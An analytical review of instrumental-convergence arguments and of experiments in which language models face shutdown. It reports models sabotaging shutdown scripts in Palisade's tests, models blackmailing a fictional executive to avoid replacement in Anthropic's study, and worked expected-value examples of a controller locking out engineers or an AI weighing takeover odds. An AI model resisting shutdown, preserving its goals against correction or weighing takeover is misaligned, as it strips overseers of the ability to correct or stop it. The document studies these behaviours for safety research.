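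In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a procedure picks one of three end states at random, ignoring rewards. Two of the three require staying alive, so it usually survives. They count this as a tendency to seek power, but the procedure has no goal and no reason to avoid the ghost. It would not take a longer route or give anything up to stay alive. The wider theorem therefore covers many more systems than the one for optimal agents, but for some of them it implies much less about what they would do if someone tried to stop them.

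Turner and Tadepalli also consider a more realistic case, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. Far more game screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player has left the first room than if it has stayed there. For most reward functions, an agent that chooses the best final screen will therefore leave the room. But a learning algorithm must first be able to find the exit. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave, so no change to the rewards can retarget it to the other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, probably can be retargeted.

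Turner and Tadepalli think this pattern is general. Better training methods are more retargetable, meaning that engineers can get an agent to do more things by changing the reward. They expect that, for most reward functions, sufficiently advanced methods will train agents that seek power in the real world. They label part of this argument speculation. The argument holds only if a trained agent pursues goals of its own and different training rewards produce different goals.

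### Goals that fit the training

Even if most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, a trained agent may not be trying to maximize its reward function. Turner argued this in a 2022 essay, and Turner and Tadepalli repeat it as a caveat. During training, rewards change the agent's parameters in ways that make some behaviour more likely. The agent might behave as the rewards encourage without having reward as its goal, and it might behave differently in a new situation.

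Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept this and ask which goals an agent might have learned instead. They consider all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and call these the training-compatible goal set. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end are both goals compatible with that training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

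Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in an unfamiliar state, where it can shut down or do something else. The training-compatible set places no restrictions on rewards in states that the agent never visited, so swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other unvisited state gives a new reward function that still fits the training. If the agent can return to the other state repeatedly, it collects that reward many times but the shutdown reward only once, so avoiding shutdown is better after the swap.

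If there are *n* states suitable for such a swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. This minimum is half for one suitable state, three quarters for three and 99% for 99. The number of suitable states rises as the discount rate approaches 1, because repeated visits are worth more when future rewards count for more.

This improves on counting all conceivable goals, but it depends on several strong assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list. They assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. They also assume that rewards are never negative, so staying on can't be worse than neutral. Without this last assumption, a robot could receive negative rewards in every state it could reach while running, which would give it good reason to shut down.

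Krakovna and Kramar's treatment of shutdown also biases the comparison. They let an agent collect the shutdown reward only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let it collect a terminal state's reward at every step forever, as the robot does in the kitchen. Either choice is defensible, but a one-time reward doesn't fit an agent that wants to be off for as long as possible.

The theorem also requires that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training, and that the shutdown state is new. If developers often switched the agent off during training, and being off now counts as the same state, the theorem doesn't apply. It might apply if being off in a new building counted as a different state from being off in the laboratory, but only because of how someone chose to describe the states.

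### From most goals to likely goals

Counting goals gives a probability only if the goals are all equally likely, or if the differences in likelihood happen to cancel out. Suppose training makes it 99% likely that the robot ends up with one of the 6 assignments in which being off has the highest reward. It will then almost always switch off, although 18 of the 24 assignments favour staying on. The theorem still holds in this case, but it would be wrong to predict from it that the robot will probably stay on.

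Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that they count every permutation equally, though some may be more likely in practice than others. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which the count leaves out. They reply that it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about the difficulty of alignment, and the theorem doesn't support it. They also say explicitly that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power.

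Krakovna and Kramar respond by restricting the count to goals that fit the training. This excludes many goals, but the same problem comes up again among those that remain. In CoinRun, an example they use themselves, the compatible goals include reward functions that favour any given unvisited state. The agent actually learned to go to the end of the level rather than to seek the coin. That habit is simple and closely connected with what the developers had rewarded, which suggests that training doesn't pick randomly from everything compatible with the data.

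The counts also leave out most of what an agent may lose by seeking power. Suppose that resisting shutdown permanently lowers the reward of the earlier robot, with independent rewards between 0 and 1, by the same amount wherever it goes afterwards. If the loss is zero, staying on is best for 75% of reward functions. A loss of 0.25 reduces this to about 50%, and a loss of 0.5 to about 27%. Staying on still gives the robot more options in every case, so most goals would favour it if resisting shutdown didn't lower the reward. The theorems therefore support the value claim better than the pursuit claim.

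In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that there are serious problems with using the leading theorems to support the claim that artificial agents are likely to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he extends the criticism to the other leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity. As Tarsney notes, Thorstad's case is mainly negative. If a theorem fails to show that AI systems will seek power, it doesn't follow that they won't.

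Tarsney also argues that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it has little chance of success and would lose a lot by failing. None of the theorems gives that probability, and he thinks calculating it would require well-founded assumptions about the agent's goals and what it could lose.

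### How the description of states changes the count

The robot example treats being off as one state and being on as three. Suppose instead that the robot can choose where to shut down, and each place counts as a separate end state. With three places to shut down and three ways to stay on, half of the 720 ways to assign six distinct rewards favour shutting down. With five places to shut down, the share rises to 5/8. The robot's power just before it chooses a place to shut down is then 5/6, compared with 3/4 if it stays on. The physical situation may be the same in all three cases.

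Turner and Tadepalli discuss a similar problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose the agent has five possible first actions, and all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. If its choice depends on a separate reward for each action, most settings of those rewards lead it to choose a fatal one. If its choice depends on rewards for where it ends up later, most settings lead it to climb down, because many more outcomes are available if it survives.

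Turner and Tadepalli reasonably answer that people want AI systems that can achieve a range of outcomes, so a system that can only be retargeted from one immediate action to another is less useful and less worrying. This is a reason to count outcomes, but it doesn't settle how finely to divide them. Someone who cares where the robot is when it shuts down will divide them differently from someone who only cares whether it is running.

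Tarsney avoids some of this difficulty by comparing what an agent can bring about. Once an agent has been destroyed, it can no longer influence events. If it survives, it could do nothing and let events unfold as they would have without it, or it could intervene. Survival therefore allows every outcome that destruction would, plus others, however one divides up the outcomes. He admits that this is somewhat idealized. People who have just failed to switch off a robot, for example, will probably behave differently from people who succeeded, even if the robot then stands still.

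### Tarsney's theorems on power

Tarsney's 2025 paper develops this comparison into a set of theorems. It replaces Markov decision processes with finite decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. An agent's utility depends only on that outcome. This avoids the assumption, made in most of the earlier work, that goals are rewards added up over time.

A position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could produce by choosing different strategies. More power means a larger set of lotteries. Tarsney considers an agent with random final goals. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes does not change how likely a goal is, that no kind of goal is ruled out, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

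He then proves two main positive results. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some additional ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. More money, energy or computing power might come close to meeting this second condition by improving the agent's chances whatever it wants.

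The results also support gathering information. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can always act as it would have without the information, so its set of lotteries never gets smaller. In practice, agents can rarely gather information without giving something up, and most choices close off some options while opening others. Tarsney accepts that real options will almost never fit his conditions exactly, but thinks the results may still be useful approximations.

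Tarsney also proves that there's no way to rank every possible position by power so that a random agent always tends to choose the higher one. Suppose there are four outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

An agent that wants only to avoid one of the four outcomes prefers A, because its expected utility is 1 there and 5/6 in B, whereas an agent that wants only one of the four prefers B, because its expected utility is 1/2 there and 1/3 in A. This remains true however one rearranges the outcomes, so one can't determine by counting permutations which position gives more power. To predict which position an unknown agent would choose, one has to know whether it is more likely to be easy or hard to please.

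An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself. It could then turn down an option that would otherwise have the highest expected utility, so no subgoal would be certain for every agent. Tarsney suggests that someone who knew nothing about an agent's goals would have no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it, so a general tendency to seek power might remain. This reply is weaker for a system that developers have trained to avoid taking control. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open the possibility that their values will reliably make them uninterested in power or safe to trust with it.

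The theorems are most useful for predicting behaviour when an agent could gain almost complete control. An agent that can bring about any outcome is at least as well off as it could be in any other position, however easy it is to please. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, so most agents that maximize expected utility would be tempted by it unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a lot to get it. Tarsney contrasts this with a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals are far from absolute power and trying to get more is usually risky. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what AI agents will do in such a world.

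## The case that convergence is weaker than claimed

Gallow, like Tarsney, considers an agent with random final goals, but he finds much less support for Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are entirely unknown. For a given decision, he works out which desires would make each option rational and how probable those desires are. He finds that Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, options that preserve its desires and options that allow it more choices later. Of these, only preserving desires is on Bostrom's list. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources.

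### Random desires and a single choice

Gallow represents Sia's desires by a function that gives a number to every world, where a world is a way things could turn out for all Sia knows. The better a world satisfies Sia's desires, the higher its number. He draws the numbers at random under three conditions. Every world has the same expected number, so nothing favours one world over another in advance. Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above this average as below it. The numbers are independent, so learning how much Sia wants one world gives no information about how much it wants any other.

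Gallow includes Sia's choice in the description of each world because Sia might care about what it does as well as about what results. If it most wants to calculate digits of pi, it may prefer to go on calculating rather than take a break to turn people's atoms into something useful, and Gallow doesn't want to rule that out by assumption. He notes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and Turner and colleagues, use descriptions that leave the choice out.

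Suppose Sia makes only one choice, between two options. Under Gallow's conditions, it is equally likely to prefer either option, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is leaving it alone.

With three or more options, certainty starts to have an advantage. Suppose one option leads for sure to one world, whose value is drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the other two options is a coin toss between two worlds of its own. The expected value of a coin toss is the average of two independent draws from that distribution, and its variance is only 1/2 because high and low draws partly cancel out.

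The sure outcome still beats each gamble half the time. But the best of the three options has to beat both of the others, which usually takes a high value, and the sure outcome is more likely than either gamble to have one. Its leads over the two gambles have a correlation of 2/3, because both depend on the same draw of its value. The probability that both leads are positive is therefore 1/4 + arcsin(2/3)/(2π), or about 37%. Each gamble is best about 32% of the time. With no bias, each option would be best about 33% of the time.

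This effect is small. If each gamble were spread evenly over ten worlds instead of two, the sure outcome would be best about 43% of the time. Its chance of being best could never exceed 50%, because Gallow proves that each of *n* options has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, so with three options the other two have at least 25% each. The sure outcome is also the worst option as often as it is the best.

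It is also unclear which way this bias would push Sia in practice. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance than not gathering them. Cognitive enhancement probably leaves more to chance, since Sia can't know what it would choose once it was cleverer. A plan to wipe out humanity might depend on how people responded, which would be hard to predict. Even a bias towards an option doesn't make that option likely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

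### Preserving desires and keeping options open

The bias towards preserving desires is larger. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and can first adopt new desires that would lead it to choose *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it can choose between two worlds, one where it gets *a* and one where it gets *b*. If it changes them, it ends up in a third world, where it gets *a* with new desires. If the strength of its present desire for each world is drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the three is equally likely to be the one it wants most now. Keeping its desires is therefore better two thirds of the time.

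Gallow claims only that the probability is more than half, and he expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions. He also gives a case where it fails. Sia wants to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it makes Sia want to press only the right button, and pressing the right button makes Sia want to press only the left one again. Sia should press the left button now and accept the change in its desires, because otherwise it would never get what it wants.

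The bias towards later choices can be much stronger. Suppose there are ten prizes, one for each day, and every day Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. Sia takes the first prize only if it wants that one more than the other nine, so there is a 90% chance that it waits on the first day. With a hundred prizes, the chance is 99%. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it, or decide at each stage while predicting its later choices. Gallow finds the bias on both views.

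He denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can choose a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of Sia's possible plans begin with roulette, since it could stop after one round, two rounds, three rounds and so on, while only one begins with the safe option. If its desires are random, it will probably play. A bias towards having more choices might also give Sia a reason to keep people around, because other agents who deliberate tend to force more decisions on it.

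### What the random draw leaves out

A defender of the thesis can answer that looking at a single choice misses the value of resources. Money, for example, is useful mostly because it lets people choose among more things later. An agent with a new power supply can leave it unused or put it to any of a hundred uses, so it is much like the agent with a hundred prizes, where the bias is very strong. Tarsney's theorems give the same result for an agent that keeps all its old options and gains new ones.

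Gallow's independence condition also makes resources look less useful than they are for familiar kinds of goal. An agent that wants a world with 1,000 paperclips would probably want one with 1,001 about as much or slightly more. In Gallow's random draw, the second world could just as easily be its least favourite. Goals drawn this way rarely involve wanting more or less of anything. If the draw included only goals of making as much as possible of something physical, more energy would help achieve nearly all of them, provided the agent gave up nothing to get it.

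Gallow could fairly object that this restriction assumes something about what the agent wants, which the argument from orthogonality was meant to avoid. His results count heavily against the claim that survival and resource acquisition are favoured in every kind of decision, whatever the agent's desires. They count much less against the claim that agents with the sorts of goals people might give them would accept extra resources at no loss to themselves. Gallow also notes that having more options can have drawbacks, since a larger menu takes longer to consider and may cause resentment and competition.

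### Whether dropping a goal is a mistake

Gallow thinks goal preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler reject that item in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that when an agent abandons a goal, it isn't thereby failing to take the means to a goal it has.

For example, suppose someone wants to run a marathon in April and trains every day in January. On 1 February she stops wanting to run it, and she stops training. She never fails by her own standards, because she trains for as long as she has the goal. She would have failed by them if she had still wanted to run the marathon but stayed in bed every morning.

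The same reasoning applies to the paperclip factory's controller. If its goal changes overnight from paperclips to staples, it is good at pursuing paperclips on Monday and staples on Tuesday. Being good at choosing how to reach a goal doesn't give it a reason on Tuesday to regret the change.

The controller might well have a reason on Monday to prevent the change, however, if it could see the change coming. Let V₀ be its goal on Monday, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the state of the factory in each following week. If the controller judges every future week by its Monday goal, the value of a plan is V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …, summed over the weeks it counts. Suppose it counts ten weeks, the factory makes 100,000 items a week, and an engineer plans to switch the controller's goal to staples after the third week. The factory would make 1,000,000 paperclips if the goal stayed the same and 300,000 if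 it changed. Locking the engineer out would therefore serve the Monday goal, and the controller would give up as many as 700,000 paperclips to do it.

A different controller might score each week by the goal it will have that week. Its total, V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …, is 1,000,000 whether or not the engineer changes its goal, because 100,000 staples in a staple week count as much as 100,000 paperclips in a paperclip week. This controller has no reason to keep the engineer out, and it might even favor a switch to a goal that was easier to satisfy.

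Bostrom's argument for goal preservation concerns agents that judge the future by what they want now. The reply to the timing objection is that such an agent makes its mistake before the change, by letting a threat to its goal go ahead while it still has that goal.

One could still defend the objection by supposing that the controller drops the paperclip goal just when it would otherwise have to lock the door. It would then never have the goal while leaving the door open, so it would satisfy the rule of taking the means to one's goals. But this doesn't explain why the controller would give up the goal, since its calculation on Monday favored keeping the goal by 700,000 paperclips.

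The timing objection therefore seems right about what rationality forbids, but it does little to weaken the prediction that an agent with plans for the future would guard its goals. It matters more when goals drift. An agent whose goals shifted slightly with everything it learned might never face a decision about whether to allow the change, and means-end reasoning alone would give it no reason to undo the change afterwards. The objection also doesn't address other reasons an AI system might have to keep its goals, such as a trained attachment to its own values.

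### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Some goals give an agent no reason to look for resources. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing new technology or repurposing anybody's atoms would be irrational, because it would delay the delivery.

This goal is short-term and also satiable, meaning that beyond some point, more of anything doesn't help. A goal of delivering one quart of milk at some time in the next thousand years would also be satiable, but an agent with that goal might reasonably spend several centuries making sure that nothing could go wrong. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips has the same problem. A short deadline removes most of the reason for such precautions, since a plan that takes a year can't help with a delivery due in ten minutes.

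A designer could also limit how certain the agent has to be. Suppose the agent accepts any plan that has at least a 95% chance of delivering the milk. It has no reason to raise the probability to 99.9%. But walking to the shop might have a 97% chance of success, and taking control of the shop's entire supply chain might have a 98% chance. Both plans pass, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the walk. The designer has to add to the goal a preference for plans that use little and change little, which may be hard to specify.

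Limits on one goal don't help much if the agent has another goal without limits. Suppose delivering the milk is worth 100 to the agent, and every dollar it acquires is worth 0.01. Once the agent has delivered the milk, only the dollars are left to pursue, and a plan that brings in a million dollars adds 10,000. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares rely so heavily on the claim that a real system would have many goals, at least one of which it could always satisfy further.

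Developers also have commercial reasons to build systems for tasks without an obvious end, such as running a business or doing research. An instruction to make money has no stopping point unless someone supplies one. The person giving it would normally expect the system to understand some limits, and a system that understood and cared about them would be safer than one that took the instruction literally. So satiable and short-term goals are real exceptions, but people would have to choose them or train for them, and the resulting systems would be somewhat less useful. Goals that involve keeping a quantity within a range, as an animal does with its temperature, are a special case with further complications.

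*Against Instrumental Convergence* makes a more sweeping objection, that agents needn't have goals. It accepts that most utility maximizers would show convergence but claims that most possible minds aren't utility maximizers in the usual sense. One can always invent a utility function to fit an agent's behaviour afterwards. For example, a robot that rolls in circles until its battery runs out maximizes a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of movements and 0 to every other. But this description gives no reason to expect the robot to look for a charger.

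That is a good reason not to infer that a system has goals just because it has a utility function. But counting possible minds has the same weakness as counting possible goals, because developers don't choose minds at random. They keep systems that complete tasks and get around obstacles, and discard those that don't. A system selected this way may still not maximize anything consistently, but it is more likely than a random mind to act as if it had goals.

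### Deferring to someone who knows more

An agent can also have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed in 2016, a robot wants to do what a person would want but isn't sure what that is. It can take the action it is considering, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off before it acts.

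Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The robot's three choices then have these values:

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, provided that the person knows what the action is worth and vetoes it only when it is harmful.

Waiting is better by 4, which is the expected harm that the veto prevents, so the robot would give up as much as 4 to keep the off switch working. Its reason is instrumental, just like the coffee robot's reason to disable the switch. But the coffee robot has a fixed objective, so it learns nothing about whether coffee is worth fetching when a person reaches for the switch.

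The example assumes the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, and let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10, and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *e*, so the robot defers if it is more likely to be wrong about the action than the person is.

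If the robot is 60% sure that the action is good, as before, but the person is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, so the robot still waits. But if the robot becomes 95% sure, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5. The robot then has a reason to go ahead, and to stop the person from interfering if that is easy to do. If the robot were certain and the person never made a mistake, acting and waiting would both be worth 10.

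The main difficulty with relying on a system's uncertainty about what people want is that a capable system would learn a great deal about it, and the more it learned, the less it would gain from asking. That might be harmless if its conclusions were right, since it would then do what people wanted. But if its designers had left people's real preferences out of the possibilities it considered, it could become very confident in the wrong conclusions and treat people's attempts to stop it as mistakes.

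Even while uncertain, the robot has a reason to protect itself from other kinds of shutdown. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a power cut before the person has decided. The power cut would come whether the action was good or bad, so the robot would learn nothing from it about what the person wants. This risk lowers the value of waiting from 6 to 4.8, so the robot would give up as much as 1.2 to remove it. The off-switch game shows how a designer might remove the incentive to resist a well-informed veto, but the robot would still have an incentive to stay in operation.

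### When seizing power isn't worth the risk

The last two objections concern agents that have no reason to resist shutdown or gather resources. An agent can also have such a reason and rightly decide not to act on it. In a 2025 essay on when to worry about AI power-seeking, Carlsmith distinguishes easy from non-easy power-seeking. As *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) describes the distinction, easy plans are highly likely to succeed if the agent attempts them, while non-easy plans require the agent to take failure seriously.

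An AI system could weigh takeover against cooperation in the same way as seizure against trade. Suppose that, by the system's own standards, continuing to work with its developers is worth 80, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one 0. Attempting a takeover then has a higher expected value than cooperating only if the chance of success is above 80%, so the system would reject a plan with a 50% chance and choose one with a 98% chance.

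The threshold depends on how well the system expects to do if it cooperates. If it expected its developers to retrain it, so that cooperating was worth only 10, a takeover with a 30% chance of success would look attractive. Difficulty therefore doesn't rule out power-seeking, but forecasters need to know what the system stands to lose. When a takeover wouldn't be easy, developers can influence the decision through better monitoring, which lowers the chance of success, or through an arrangement that gives the system more of what it wants, which raises the value of cooperating.

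When power is easy to seize, the risk of failure does little to deter a system from seizing it. The system might still decline if, like one version of the coffee robot, it valued leaving people in control. Whether it seizes power in such cases therefore depends almost entirely on its values. Bostrom's argument about a superintelligence without serious rivals concerns this kind of case.

The natural reply to the objection from costs is that more capable systems will face lower costs, so easy cases will become more common. Gallow, who has heard this reply in conversation, doesn't accept it. He says a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that costs will be low means assuming something about the agent's desires. If orthogonality is true, intelligence alone can't justify that assumption.

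He is right about some drawbacks. An agent that hated spending time away from its calculations might hate it just as much after becoming more capable. But a plan's chance of success doesn't depend on what the agent likes. A more capable agent can usually carry out the same plan faster and with less risk, which reduces the drawbacks for most of the goals it might have. Greater capability can also improve the peaceful alternatives. A very capable agent might earn so much by trading that cooperation was worth 99, and then even a 98% chance of a successful takeover would not be enough. Whether capability makes a takeover more tempting depends on whether the takeover's prospects improve faster than the alternatives.

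These calculations support Thorstad's point, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, that the argument that AI would disempower humanity needs a strong version of the thesis. Even if most agents had some use for power, they could all still choose to cooperate.

Taylor gives a different reason not to take much comfort from large drawbacks to seeking power, which is that they deter only an agent that weighs them properly. He argues that training could make language models tend to seek power whether or not it is useful, for example by bringing out a power-hungry character they have learned to imitate. He also expects their abilities to be uneven. A model might be excellent at hacking, where training is effective because success is easy to check, but poor at judging whether a given break-in would advance a larger plan. It could then carry out a damaging attack as part of a takeover attempt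 with no plausible chance of working.

Taylor thinks the danger from models that seek power because of the character they are playing could arrive earlier than the danger from rational power-seeking. If he is right, today's systems might attempt a takeover even if doing so would be irrational for them. But his argument doesn't defend the convergence thesis against the objection, because such a model isn't pursuing power as a means to its final goal. Its behaviour would be evidence for a different theory.

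### Whether the thesis predicts anything

Arepo (2026) makes a more general objection in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, argues that people have used "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction about the world, and suspects that no definition can fix this. Arepo thinks that the thesis, on the best interpretation he or she can find, does much worse than a good high-level model of AI behaviour should. Arepo also groups it with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had any evidence, few of which have come true.

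This complaint has some merit. Tarsney, Arbital and Gallow all use different thresholds for convergence, and "power" is no clearer. Gallow points out that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring any costs, then power is useful by definition. But that doesn't show that a superintelligence would seek power, since birthday candles that cost nothing are useful in the same sense and nobody expects a superintelligence to hoard them.

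A loose thesis is also easy to protect from evidence. If a robot disables its off switch, a supporter can call this self-preservation. If it leaves the switch alone, the supporter can say that disabling it was too costly, that the robot didn't understand its situation or that its goal was too short-term. Each explanation may be correct. But unless the supporter says in advance which conditions hold, no behaviour could count against the thesis. Arepo criticizes how people have applied the thesis to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, and more generally how heavily predictions of AI takeover rely on it.

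One reply is that people can recognize a means without knowing the end. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. An observer could infer that technologically advanced aliens had built it without knowing what it was for, because many different goals could lead to such a design. The example shows that the idea of a shared means has some content. But the observer is explaining a machine that already exists, and predicting what an unknown agent will build is much harder.

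Another reply treats the thesis as a claim about plans rather than minds. Zack M. Davis, quoted in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, describes instrumental convergence as "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans)". For example, nearly every plan for running a factory includes a power supply, whoever makes the plan. Read this way, the value claim can be quite exact, because one could list the plans that would achieve each of a thousand goals and count how many use more energy.

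The post that quotes Davis objects that such a fact isn't enough to predict what an AI system will do, because the prediction also depends on how the system tends to select plans. Dangerous plans may be numerous and still almost never come up if the system copies the plans people usually make, but they may come up often if it searches widely and keeps whatever scores highest. The post accepts that powerful AI systems might well select dangerous plans, but argues that we can't know this without studying how they choose.

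That answers part of Arepo's objection, but the rest still holds. The general statement that many agents will pursue certain subgoals across a wide range of situations is too loose for any one experiment to refute, but an experiment could refute a narrower one. One such statement is that the coffee robot should disable its switch only if the risk of shutdown is high enough to justify what it gives up by doing so. An experimenter who fixed the risk and the loss beforehand could find that a real system did the opposite or ignored the risk. Arepo would prefer to replace the thesis with a better-grounded framework. That framework would still have to explain why a robot sent for coffee might care about its off switch, and it would probably include this calculation.

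## What experiments with language models show

Since late 2024, several research groups have put language models into simulated situations where a shutdown would interrupt a task or end the model's use. The model works as an agent that can run commands, read files or send emails, and it usually writes out its reasoning before it acts. Some models allow the shutdown and others interfere with it. Researchers disagree about why models interfere, and only some of the explanations would support the convergence thesis.

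### Palisade Research's shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, gave models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and then answered more problems.

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs when Palisade did not tell it to comply. When Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

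Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports a larger Palisade study of thirteen models, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Without an instruction to comply, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Schlatter and colleagues added that the model should allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they wrote that the instruction took priority over any other.

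Chin gives a much higher figure for Grok 4 under the strengthened instructions, about 90%. The two figures may come from different versions of the test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda point out in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) that Palisade varied both the wording of the instructions and whether they appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user writes anything).

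Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence about whether future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were leading to catastrophe. The test involved one harmless task, and when models were told to allow the shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. He also finds it unsurprising that models kept going when they weren't told this, because they had a task and no reason to think that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. But the coffee robot disables its switch for the same reason, so a supporter of the convergence thesis could say that the result is unsurprising because the thesis predicts it.

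### The same test with clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, built a close copy of Palisade's test and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes of each version. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately after the warning. If it looked through some files first and then allowed the shutdown, that counted as a failure.

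| What the instructions contained | Episodes in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Only the maths task | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown warning might appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
| A statement that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model would replace this one, which would be wiped | 100% |
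| Only the maths task, with the shutdown request arriving after the model had finished it | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes of each of the last three versions.

In the 93% of episodes outside the first row's 7%, Gemini didn't always sabotage the shutdown. It often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which many users would want. A perfect score doesn't rule out rare resistance either, since a model that resisted in 0.3% of episodes would have about a 5% chance of showing none in 1,000. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a larger sample or a modified test might bring some resistance back.

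Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions caused the resistance. The user had asked Gemini both to finish the maths and to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. Gemini's written reasoning mentioned the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant episodes in the first version and 89% of those in the second. They compare the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably assume that the real challenge is to take the key without ending the game.

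Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may have come from models that were already trying to comply. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown, and the strict measure counted that as failure. The new wording corrected this error as well as setting the priority.

### Blackmail and replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of sixteen models from several companies. Each model had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair. As Chin describes, several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made this less common but did not eliminate it. Anthropic had deliberately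 removed less harmful ways to avoid the shutdown, and it reported no such behaviour in real use.

In one version of the study that is especially relevant to the convergence thesis, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal, and the emails said that the replacement model had exactly the same goals and performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. According to a passage from the study quoted by a commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, some models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad. Others doubted that the new model really had the same goals. Some simply asserted things such as "Self-preservation is critical" or invented rules that permitted their actions.

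An agent that cares only about results should usually welcome a better successor with the same goals, just as the coffee robot can accept shutdown if another robot will finish the delivery. Suppose the present model would achieve 80 by its own standards, while its successor would achieve 90 if it shared those standards and 0 if it didn't. If resisting loses it nothing, the present model has a reason to resist only when it thinks the chance of shared standards is below 80/90, or about 89%. Distrust of the successor could explain some of the blackmail, but not a model that treats its own survival as important without considering what the successor would do. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the scenario.

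Chin reports that Claude was also much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real. We would expect the opposite if Claude saw blackmail mostly as a move in a game. The escape-room explanation fits Gemini's behaviour in the maths test fairly well, but it is harder to apply to the blackmail test.

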